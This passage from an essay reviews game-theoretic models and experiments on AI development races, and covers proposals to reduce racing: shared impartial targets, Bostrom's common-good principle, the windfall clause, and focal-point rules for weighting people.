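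Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb and were spending heavily to build one. The example fits, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness.

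In the last version of the 2013 model, every team knows every other team's capability, so the leader needs to cut safety only enough to deter the team in second place. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses a safety level s. The second team can match the leader's score only by reducing its own safety to s − Δ, and with enmity e, it would rather lose if (1 − e)s is at least as large as s − Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. When enmity is low, a small lead is enough for the leader to be careful, and the danger falls smoothly as enmity falls.

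The risk of disaster in each version, with µ at 0.5, is as follows:

| Enmity | Two teams, nobody knows any capability | Five teams, nobody knows any capability | Two teams, each knows its own | Two teams, both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 60% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 19% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

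Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every column, but by very different amounts. These percentages are not forecasts for AI, because nobody knows what µ is, and a larger µ makes every race safer. A larger µ can even mean that adding teams reduces the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because the winner of a larger field is more likely to be skilled enough to take precautions and still win.

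### When developers can wait

The teams in these models decide once how careful to be, but in practice a developer can also hold a dangerous system back until it understands the system better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and pass through three levels of knowledge at random speeds. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the third level, the technology is completely safe and always works. A state gets 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster.

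To derive their condition for patience, suppose both states are at the second level and each expects the other to wait. Each has an even chance of reaching the safe version first, so waiting is worth −e/2. If one of them uses the weaker version now, the race ends with probability q, which includes a small probability d of disaster. Otherwise nothing happens and they go back to waiting. Using the weaker version is therefore worth −d − (1 − q)e/2, so a state will wait only if qe is no more than 2d.

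If the weaker version has a 50% chance of ending the race and a 1% chance of causing a disaster, both states will wait only if enmity is 0.04 or less. If the chance of disaster is 10%, that threshold rises to 0.4. So rivals who want only slightly different things may still rush out a technology that seems nearly safe.

In this model, higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster, at least if the rivals settle on the safest equilibrium available to them. Making the technology safer, however, can raise the risk. In an example where one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3, both states hold back the most powerful version if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Once that chance falls below about 17%, both use it at every stage. A safety improvement that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

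Making AI partly safer is more likely to backfire when rivals are on fairly good terms. They may be holding back the most powerful version, and a partial improvement can tempt them to use it. Bitter enemies would be using that version anyway, so making it safer simply helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a safety method until it greatly reduces the danger. Developers with a shared goal might instead be inclined to publish every improvement as soon as they found it.

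Whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one also depends on the level of enmity. When enmity is moderate, a state that has fallen behind waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. When enmity is high and the weaker technology works fairly well, the state that is behind takes the risk of using what it has. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the state can get the same performance more safely.

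### What a shared target leaves in place

These models represent enmity as a single number, whatever its source. Rivals who agree on the target, like the two vaccine teams, may still both want the prize, so an impartial target can remove only part of their enmity.

Suppose a developer values its own success at 100, of which 60 is the good its AI would do and 40 is its own profit, power and standing. It values the success of a rival with a different target at 10, so its enmity is 0.9. If the two adopt the same impartial target, the rival's success is worth 60, because the rival's AI would do the same good but the rival would keep the prize. Enmity falls to 0.4. With two teams that know nobody's capability and µ at 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 72% to 38%. With five teams it falls only from 89% to 75%. The enmity that remains comes entirely from the prize. (If a rival only half believes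 the pledge, its enmity will fall by less.)

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) illustrates how strong the commercial motive could be on its own. Each of its three laboratories wants only to survive, to finish soon, and to win a commercial prize. A surviving lab has a business worth some amount, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times that amount. A surviving loser therefore has a quarter of what the winner has, which in the 2013 model would be an enmity of 0.75, even though the labs don't disagree about values.

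The labs are in a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Knowledge about safety builds up over time, so going slowly usually reduces the danger. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

When the three labs compete, each spends half of its computing power on capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint value would allow each lab to spend only 0.06% of its computing power on capability research. They would then take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the rule could add at most 12 months of delay, the best one would still leave a 47% chance.

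The competing labs go faster than the common rule would allow because they want the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger it creates, since the other two bear the rest. Gan removed these causes from the model one at a time. Removing the contest for the prize first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If each lab is first made to count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and then removing the contest accounts for only 39% of that reduction. The prize's share depends on the order because the two causes multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, it is 65%.

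These figures depend on judgements about a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research, which meant the contest had to account for whatever speed his other assumptions could not explain. When he started from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's average share of the gap fell to 44%. Readers can reasonably conclude that a commercial prize can drive a dangerous race without any conflict over values, but not that it explains 65% of the race now under way.

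A single well-meaning company also has limited influence in the model. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement if all three followed the rule. Gan argues that a voluntary agreement on speed would not hold, since each lab would gain by breaking it, and that the safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026 do not remove that incentive.

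Changing the prize has a much larger effect. If the prize makes up a quarter of the labs' total value instead of half, with all else equal, the labs spend 8% of their computing power on research and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. In an ideal case where every lab immediately publishes its discoveries about capability, no lab can get ahead, and they all slow to the pace of the common rule on their own. Real publication would fall short of this. Labs would delay releases and keep some work private, and foreign competitors would read whatever was published.

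Fear of disaster may restrain developers even if they share neither a target nor the prize. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that care only about profit and can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the leading AI gets ahead of that research. Both firms would gain from keeping to the pace of safety research only if the danger of racing outweighs the profit growth they would give up. For example, if racing made their profits grow 10% a year faster, it would have to carry a risk of disaster equivalent to more than about 10% a year.

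When the danger is low, the firms always race. When it is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A public commitment to a common goal seems most likely to help in this middle range, because it could shift expectations without having to change what either firm wants. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

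### How people behave in a small race

All these models assume that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how 338 people recruited online behaved in a simple race. Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round, each company chose between safe development, which moved it forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

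Unsafe development also earned players more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who finished ahead won a much larger prize of 100 units, which the players split if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a player who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of a setback.

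The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A person's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices either. The researchers also compared four simple strategies mathematically. Starting safely and then copying the other player was the only equilibrium at 90%, while always choosing unsafe development was an equilibrium at 60%, but people seem to have missed much of that difference.

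Players paid more attention to each other. When two players were level, one who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe development next if the opponent had just chosen it. Position mattered too, though the evidence is weaker. When both had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out what players had done in the first round. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. The researchers looked for these effects only after their original predictions had failed, so the effects need retesting before anyone relies on them.

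The players were strangers with no reason to dislike each other and no values at stake, yet they often chose the unsafe option. This fits the idea that a prize and a rival are enough to make people take risks. But every pair competed for the same prize under the same rules, so the experiment does not show how much more safely they would have played if they had shared the prize. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas AI developers would also be risking other people's lives. That might make developers more careful, but it might not if they thought their rivals would take the same risk anyway.

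## Sharing the gains: the common-good principle and windfall promises

Developers who agree on what an AI should serve may still race for the profit, power and standing that go to the winner. One remedy is to promise much of the gains to everyone, including the losers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues for such promises, and other researchers later developed one of its suggestions into the windfall clause, an outline contract. The argument is fairly strong for developers who mainly want wealth, but much weaker for those who want power.

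### Why rivals might collaborate

Bostrom expected most of the harm from a race to come from neglected precautions, and some from attacks on rivals' projects. Countries or companies that worked together could take their time and spend more on safety. They could also share what they learned about controlling AI, although Bostrom admitted they would probably also share ideas for making it more capable.

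Companies could collaborate without forming one joint laboratory. They could merge or buy stakes in each other, so that each profits if the other wins.

He expected larger collaborations to spread the gains more widely. Each sponsor would want at least a fair share, and more outsiders would have a friend or relative in the project. Members would also have to give up less to be generous. If 90% of humanity already belonged to the project, its members could raise everyone else to their own level by giving up no more than 10% of what they had.

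Fairness is one reason to share the gains widely, because a superintelligence would endanger people who never agreed to the risk. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She bears the risk like everyone else, so she should get some of the benefit if things go well.

Bostrom also thought that sharing was prudent. It would weaken the motive to race, and it would help a project that could prove its generosity attract more supporters and make fewer enemies. His other prudential argument applies even to a selfish developer that expects to do well in a race.

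### A small certain share or a chance of everything

If the universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one unclaimed galaxy for every person alive. Bostrom thought most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. This illustrates diminishing returns, where each extra unit of something adds less satisfaction than the one before.

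An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a developer's satisfaction is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so each tenfold increase adds one point. It now has 1 unit (0 points), and the winner of the race will have a trillion, or 10¹² (12 points). If the developer has a 50% chance of winning and otherwise keeps its 1 unit, racing gives it 6 points on average. A guaranteed million units also gives it 6 points, so it should prefer any guaranteed share larger than a millionth of the total to racing. If its satisfaction rose in direct proportion to its resources, it would need a guaranteed half to match the average result of racing.

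A millionth is still much more than an equal share. If 8 billion people split the trillion units equally, each would get 125 units, worth 2.1 points, and a developer with more than about a 17% chance of winning would rather gamble. So developers might agree to give away nearly everything because of diminishing returns, but still not agree to take the same share as everyone else. Giving a millionth each to a thousand leading developers would close this gap and use only 0.1% of the total. This would not be strictly impartial, but Bostrom thought an ethical project could set aside a modest portion for the people who made it succeed.

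Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn apply similar reasoning to values. They argue that an extremely rich world could satisfy many different ideals with a tiny part of its wealth, so it should give each of them something. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, about six doublings, 5% of its output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. A country might become so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone on Earth an excellent quality of life, and whether it gave 0.1% or 10% would then matter much less than whether it gave anything.

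They make the same point about a planner who cares mainly about people's wish to eat meat, and only slightly about animals. In a poor economy, this planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the economy grows, the planner can eventually afford to discourage it, and even a very slight concern for animals is enough reason to do so.

If rivals could count on this, many would have less to fear from losing. A religious community that wanted to keep its land and traditions could do so at almost no cost to the winner. But the argument applies only to wishes that other people oppose mainly because of the expense. A small share of the world's wealth could not satisfy a movement that wants nobody anywhere to drink alcohol.

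### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Bostrom wanted collaboration to start as early as possible, while nobody knew which project would finish first. He borrowed the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. Developers who do not know who will win are partly behind such a veil, so a promise to share the gains works like insurance against losing.

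Suppose that five developers with the same logarithmic satisfaction have equal chances of winning the trillion units. Racing gives each an expected 2.4 points of satisfaction, and a guaranteed fifth gives each 11.3, so they should all agree to share. If one of them then pulls ahead, it should still prefer its fifth until it is about 94% sure of winning, but at 99% it would want at least 76% of the total. A developer whose satisfaction rose in proportion to its resources would want to leave the agreement as soon as its chance of winning exceeded one in five.

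In 2014, few people took superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate about it, and Bostrom worried that a formal collaboration might speed up AI before anyone knew how to control it. He therefore suggested starting with a moral norm, which he called the common good principle. Under this principle, nobody should build superintelligence except to benefit all people, and its builders should be guided by "widely shared ethical ideals".

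He left the wording vague on purpose. Individuals and organisations could adopt the principle voluntarily at first, and governments could later turn it into laws and treaties with specific, verifiable requirements. A note in the book adds that "benefit" should take account of animals and any digital minds, and that developers may not substitute their own moral intuitions for those of the wider community. The principle allows private ownership of superintelligent systems, provided people choose that system of ownership for everyone's good.

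A reader quoted in *Superintelligence 28* predicted that everyone would support the principle until somebody gained an advantage, and that the leader would then refuse to share. By 2026 that point was closer. Investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic about equally in April, which suggests that they could not tell which would end up ahead, but they had already ruled out most of the world's companies. OpenAI and Anthropic still have a reason to insure each other, but little selfish reason to insure a company that has almost no chance of winning.

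### The windfall clause

Bostrom's book also suggests how a business could follow the principle and still make money. A company would pay its shareholders as usual until its profits passed a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and everything above that would go to all of humanity.

Researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI worked out this idea in more detail. Under the clause that O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, describe, a company would sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit:

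| Annual profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit within the band | Total owed at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% of all profit |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18% of all profit |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 47% of all profit |

*The Windfall Clause* treats annual profits of 1% of world output as the point where a windfall begins, and found no company in history that had reached it. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. A company with profits of 2% of world output would owe about a tenth of them. Small payments would start before profits reached 1%, which would let a company get used to paying and make it harder to claim later that it had never meant to be bound.

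A company might sign a windfall promise to improve its reputation and to attract researchers who want to work for a responsible employer. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study that found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. Signing might also discourage governments from seizing the company or taxing it heavily. These benefits would begin at once, even though the company might never have to make the donations.

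Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo for the atomic bomb, made a similar offer in 1946. It had made so much money that it feared criticism and nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to how large the profits were.

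American company directors must act in the company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors could still promise away hundreds of billions of dollars, because courts would look at the expected cost when the directors signed. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, a year in which the company had been valued at only $100 million. The more than $5.3 billion he eventually made from the options did not make them an unreasonable reward at the time.

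The estimate of the promise's expected cost assumes that a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in 2010 dollars. It would then owe about $488 billion a year forever. Discounted at 10% a year to the date of signing and multiplied by the 1% chance, these payments come to about $649 million. That was roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

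That figure is very sensitive to how close the windfall seems. If the same profits were ten years away instead of 41, and the company gave itself a 20% chance of earning them, the expected cost would be about $340 billion, more than 500 times as much. Directors who would approve the first promise might well refuse this one, which they might have trouble defending in court. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this problem and called the project time-sensitive.

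Because an early promise costs so little, it reveals little about the company making it. A company could sign for the good publicity whether it intends to pay or hopes never to. O'Keefe and colleagues describe signing as a costly signal of good intentions, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that it costs shareholders very little. But even an insincere company would have signed a contract that someone could try to enforce.

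### How a signatory could escape

The company could move its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed, but the contract could count the profits of the whole group. It could pay the money to shareholders as dividends before the donation fell due, but this would generally be illegal if the donation was a binding debt. It could also sell its most valuable AI to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing from a full-price sale.

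It is harder to prevent a sale that happens before anyone else knows what the AI is worth. Greenman, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a well-informed shareholder who privately thinks that one of a company's units has a 30% chance of triggering the clause. The shareholder pushes the company to sell the unit to a company not bound by the clause, in return for shares, and to distribute those shares to its own shareholders. Because nobody else expects a windfall, the price is low and the seller owes little or nothing under the clause. If the windfall arrives, the original shareholders own part of a company that never promised to share it.

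A company rich enough to owe these sums might also defeat any lawsuit, or bribe or threaten the officials who enforce the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the charities that would receive the money a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. They concede that the clause cannot guarantee the rule of law will survive.

They also worried that investors would prefer companies that had not signed, which could make a responsible company less likely to win. They suggested donating shares and letting the company sell new shares with a prior claim on the windfall. But if new investors are exempt, a young company can keep selling exempt shares until the clause covers only a small part of its profits. Many legal questions also remain open, and at least one attempt to answer them has stalled. *Towards a Worldwide, Wateright Windfall Clause*, a series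 of posts on whether the contract would hold in common-law countries outside the United States, opens with a note that its author shelved the project in 2023.

### Whether a windfall promise would slow a race

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to compensate people who lose their jobs and to limit inequality. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and shorter version of their proposal, also states that sharing the money internationally could make competition between countries for the benefits of AI less hostile, but it does not estimate by how much.

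Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, tried to find out by adding the clause to the 2013 race model. In their version, the winner donates a share τ of the prize. Every developer gets some satisfaction from the donations, whoever makes them, but less than from keeping the money. If w is 0.2, for example, a developer values a donated dollar at 80 cents. Winning safely is therefore worth 1 − τw, and a rival's safe win is worth (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − w), where e is the original enmity. Dividing the second by the first and subtracting the result from 1 gives the enmity that now drives the race:

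e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

Without a clause, two developers who know nothing about anyone's capability face a 72% risk of disaster when µ is 0.5 and enmity is 0.9. If the winner must donate half the prize and w is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk to 50%. Each developer's expected payoff rises from 0.15 to 0.34, on a scale where a safe win without a clause is worth 1. If the winner had to donate about 76% of the prize, the risk would disappear and each developer's expected payoff would be 0.74. Both would be better off despite the larger donation, because a disaster would leave no prize to keep or share.

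The schedule O'Keefe and colleagues proposed would reduce the risk far less. A winner whose profits were 2% of world output would donate only about a tenth of them, which in this example lowers the risk from 72% to 70%. A clause large enough to compensate many displaced workers could therefore still be far too small to make a race much safer.

To slow a race, the donations must also pay for something that the losers value. If developers don't care about the causes that receive the money, w is 1, the two brackets in the formula cancel, and enmity stays the same however much the winner donates. Throwing away half the prize would make winning less attractive, but developers would also have less to lose from a disaster, so they would be just as willing to take risks.

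Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed. Nobody would then be at a disadvantage for signing first, but a single refusal would leave everyone unbound. They found that developers gain the most from signing when the race is most dangerous, and that developers would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. This partly answers the objection that the leader would stop sharing, because a leader that has not yet won still fears a reckless rival. Once it has won safely, it no longer has that reason to keep its promise but still owes the money.

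The model also assumes that all of the winner's gains are money the winner can share. But a developer may fear a rival's success because of what the rival's AI would do, and donating the rival's profits would not change that AI.

### Wants that no share can satisfy

Bostrom acknowledged that some wants do not have diminishing returns. If several people each want to be the richest person in the world, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Money might also someday buy things it cannot buy now. A billionaire today does not live a thousand times longer than a millionaire, but if people could exist as software, a thousand times as much computing power might buy a life that felt a thousand times longer.

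He did not think this would make every selfish person want an unlimited amount. Physics limits how far extra computing power can lengthen a single life, because each moment has to follow from the one before. He also guessed that most people would choose 2,000 extra years for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, even though the gamble averages 3,000 years.

Moral ambitions may be harder to satisfy than selfish ones. Some utilitarians think a billion galaxies would be a billion times as valuable as one, because they could support a billion times as many happy lives. A developer with this view would prefer an even chance of controlling everything to a guaranteed millionth of it. Idealists who want to fill the universe with their own idea of the good could therefore be less willing to compromise than businesspeople who want to be very rich.

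Even so, they could gain from an agreement if racing is dangerous. Suppose two developers have equal chances of winning, value resources in direct proportion to the amount, and face a 30% risk that their race will destroy everything. Racing is then worth 35% of the total to each, so both would do better with a safe, equal split. Two developers who care only about being first cannot share first place, but both would do better by drawing lots than by racing, provided the loser accepted the result.

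Control is harder to share than money. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause leaves powerful AI in private hands, and any shares a company donated under it would be non-voting. A company could give away half its profits and still decide what its AI refuses to do, whom it helps, and what it builds next. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit sharing as only one of several meanings of making AI democratic.

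In a note in his book, Bostrom suggests rewriting the clause to limit influence over humanity's future instead of dollars. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn add that power also has diminishing returns for most people, who would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. Guaranteed rights might therefore reassure the public with fewer concessions than an equal share of power would require. But the people running AI companies and governments have usually competed hard for power, so they may want it much more than most people do.

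### What newer proposals are meant to do

Some plans for sharing the gains from AI have little to do with racing. To soften economic disruption, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, suggests combining a windfall clause with a fund in which everyone born on Earth would be entitled to a share. A company could pay into such a fund and still want very much to win the race. O'Keefe and colleagues mention OpenAI's cap on investor returns as a possible variant of their windfall clause. The cap limited what individual investors could earn, but a company with such a cap can still want power.

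Altman's "ring of power" proposal was aimed at the struggle for control. Like OpenAI's goal of a personal AGI for everyone, it would spread the use of AI as well as the money. How much either would reduce racing depends on what people could do with their share. If the company that runs the systems can change or withdraw those systems, its rivals still have a reason to compete for its position.

In Gan's 2026 model, which deals with racing most directly, halving the prize's share of the laboratories' total value made the race much safer, but this would mean cutting the prize itself by at least half. The Oxford schedule would take less than half of a company's profits, even if they equalled the whole world's output.

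## Which impartial rule: whether fairness gives rivals a focal point

Two developers can both promise to serve everyone and still disagree about who "everyone" is, how much each person counts, and how to divide the gains. If they cannot negotiate or do not trust each other's statements, each has to guess which rule the other will choose. Some supporters of impartial targets hope that fairness makes this guess easy, because most people would think first of treating all living people equally. Bargaining experiments partly support that hope, but they also suggest that people are much less likely to settle on an obvious rule when one of them would do better under a different one.

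### Meeting without a plan

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea of focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where in New York City they would go to meet someone if the two had not agreed on a place, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. The station worked because each person expected the other to think of it, even though it was no better than any other place where both might go. It probably came to mind because the people he asked lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and usually reached New York by train.

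Schelling thought focal points also mattered when people wanted different things. Two countries arguing over a border might settle on a river, although each would prefer to have land on the other side, because neither can think of another line where the other would stop.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested what happens when players' interests differ slightly. In one game, people imagined playing with a University of Chicago student. Each player chose one of two Chicago skyscrapers, and a pair did well only if both chose the same one. When a match paid both players equally, people often matched by choosing the building with the more obvious name. In another version, a match at one building paid one player $100 and the other $110, and a match at the other building reversed the amounts.

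Each player in that version stood to lose at least $100 by failing to match, and to gain only $10 more by matching on the building they preferred. Yet across their experiments, Crawford and colleagues found that even tiny differences in payoff made obvious names much less useful, and many pairs failed to coordinate. A player who notices that one building pays them more may lean towards it, or may give way because they expect the other player to be greedy. Once both players are second-guessing each other, they can no longer rely on the obvious name to match.

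Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes made people better at coordinating when the payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal. In the unequal games, people succeeded about as often as theory predicts for players who ignore the names and choose at random, with odds that make the other player indifferent between the options. In the skyscraper game, such players would match about 50% of the time, no better than by tossing coins. Rivals may therefore fail to converge on a rule that favours one of them, even if they know that failure would be catastrophic.

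Focal points work better when people are dividing up objects. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) showed pairs of players valuable discs on a grid, with a base for each player, and had them claim discs without communicating. Players mostly claimed the discs on their own side, even when this gave one of them more. The layout helped them avoid clashing claims, so they wasted less, but it also made their earnings systematically unequal.

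Isoni and Robert Sugden later ran similar games with 100 people, reported in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025). Apart from claims that were a player's best choice whatever the other player did, most claims were for the least unequal shares that wasted nothing. Some players whom the layout favoured did not take advantage of it.

In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) tested whether players would rely more on an obvious split if they could not see how far their interests conflicted. They told some players only their own payoffs. Knowing these payoffs could not help the players coordinate, but they still failed to ignore them, and cues unrelated to the payoffs had only a small effect on their success. AI developers also know their own ambitions much better than their rivals',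 but the result gives little reason to think this would help them settle on an obvious rule.

### When rivals can talk

Schelling expected focal points to matter even when the parties can talk to each other, as the heads of AI companies can. If talks have a fixed deadline, there is a last moment at which each side must act without hearing the other's reply. A side that expects the obvious solution to favour it at that moment can reject every worse offer until then.

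*Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) tested this with students at the University of East Anglia. Two players had 90 seconds to divide the discs. They could click to claim a disc or drop a claim, and they could see each other's claims. They made a deal final by both ticking a box. If they were still claiming the same disc when time ran out, neither got anything. The table gives results for five of the games, each played by 72 pairs.

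| Discs | Split the layout suggested | What pairs agreed | Pairs that failed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | £5 each | 99% split equally | 1% |
| £5 and £6 | £6 and £5 | 58% followed the layout, 39% did the reverse | 3% |
| £3 and £8 | £8 and £3 | 39% followed the layout, 35% did the reverse | 24% |
| Six discs worth £10 | £3 and £7 | 82% split equally, none followed the layout | 1% |
| Seven discs worth £11 | £5 each, with £1 left unclaimed | 94% split them £5 and £6, none equally | 1% |

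Equality was a very strong focal point when players could split the money equally without giving any up. With six discs worth £10, the layout favoured an unequal split, but most pairs ignored the layout. When an equal split meant leaving £1 unclaimed, no pair chose it. When the only way to share everything was £3 for one player and £8 for the other, nearly a quarter of pairs ended with nothing.

These results are somewhat encouraging for an impartial target. People who can talk to each other usually find the most equal division that wastes nothing, and do so within a minute and a half. However, the players were equals. Any outcome open to one was open to the other, and the researchers deliberately avoided any hint that one player had earned more. The leading AI developers, by contrast, have far more money and power than most of the people they would be sharing with, and many of them probably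 think they have earned it.

### Why everyone now alive

The Arbital entry on extrapolated volition argues that "everyone now alive, counted equally" is a focal point because people who cannot persuade each other to put one person's wishes first can still agree to include everybody.

Arbital considers going beyond living humans to include all mammals, and gives three reasons against it. First, people might be wrong to think that mammals matter morally, and if they are right, their extrapolated wishes will protect mammals anyway. Second, extrapolated animals might want very strange things. In the entry's example, they outvote people and choose a world where they become god-emperors ruling over other, suffering animals. Third, people disagree about animals, and programmers who want to avoid a fight over world domination have no particular reason to take the vegans' side. Those who care about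 animals can use their own share of influence to protect them.

Arbital admits that the first two reasons would also justify extrapolating only the project's contributors. The contributors could equally reason that they might be wrong to include the rest of humanity, that their own extrapolated wishes would include everyone if that were right, and that other people's wishes might contain something horrible. So the case for including all humans but not other mammals has to rest mostly on the political reason. Other mammals are not funding the project or deciding whether to let it go ahead, and they will not be angry if someone takes over the world.

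The entry treats the dead much the same way. The physicist Leo Szilard might deserve a say, and the living can give him one if enough of them want to, but he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" if they don't. Intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe aren't here to withdraw their support either, and some might have wishes as alien as a parasitic wasp's.

By this logic, a baby or a member of a tribe that has never heard of AI should not count, because neither can help or hinder the project. Arbital still includes them, because ignoring powerless people who are alive seems crueller than ignoring the dead, because they will have to live in the future that the AI shapes, and because their relatives might object. Including them also keeps the boundary fairly simple, although Arbital would count people frozen after death if someone could revive them. These reasons are sensible, but they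 mix an argument about power with an argument about decency, and someone who cares about animals can reasonably ask why decency stops at humans.

A blog post called *Moral Alignment* proposes the wider circle. It argues for building AI to be good for all sentient beings, because an AI that served only human wishes might ignore factory-farmed animals, shrimp and insects if most people did not care about them. One commenter replied that this confuses morality with game theory. In the commenter's view, whether someone gets a vote depends on whether others need their cooperation to build the AI, not on whether they matter morally. Animals would still benefit if some of the people with votes cared about them. (The commenter allowed that powerful AI systems might need votes too, if people were cooperating with them.)

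A rule can be easy to agree on without being right. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* calls something "Schelling-good" if a very diverse population of intelligent beings would call it good when all were trying to give the same answer, and it stresses that this is different from being good. To prevent a race, developers need to agree on a rule, whether or not it is right. But a developer who is sure that the agreed rule permits a moral disaster, such as the suffering of billions of animals, still has a motive to win the race and use a better rule.

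### What equal weights take away

A commenter below the Arbital entry disputes the claim that equal votes for the living are the obvious choice. The commenter imagines five people, each with a rule that sounds principled. Alice wants equal weight for every living person, and Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their current influence in the world. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would include every human who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, would give weight to future generations. The commenter thinks these are a tiny fraction of the possible rules, and that none is so obvious that nobody could argue for another.

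The choice of rule would make a large difference. By the usual estimates, more than 100 billion people have been born, so under Dennis's rule the living would have less than a tenth of the votes. The choice between Carol's rule and Alice's would also divide the two countries most likely to race. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and about a quarter of its economic output, while China has about 17% of each. If influence follows wealth, moving from Carol's rule to Alice's would leave China's weight roughly unchanged and cut America's by more than four-fifths.

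The comment's most damaging point is that equal weights are poorly suited to securing cooperation. If fairness is meant to stop people fighting over AI, the natural method would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal weights instead sharply reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people who could start a rival project or block one. A laboratory with 8,000 employees would have about a millionth of the total weight.

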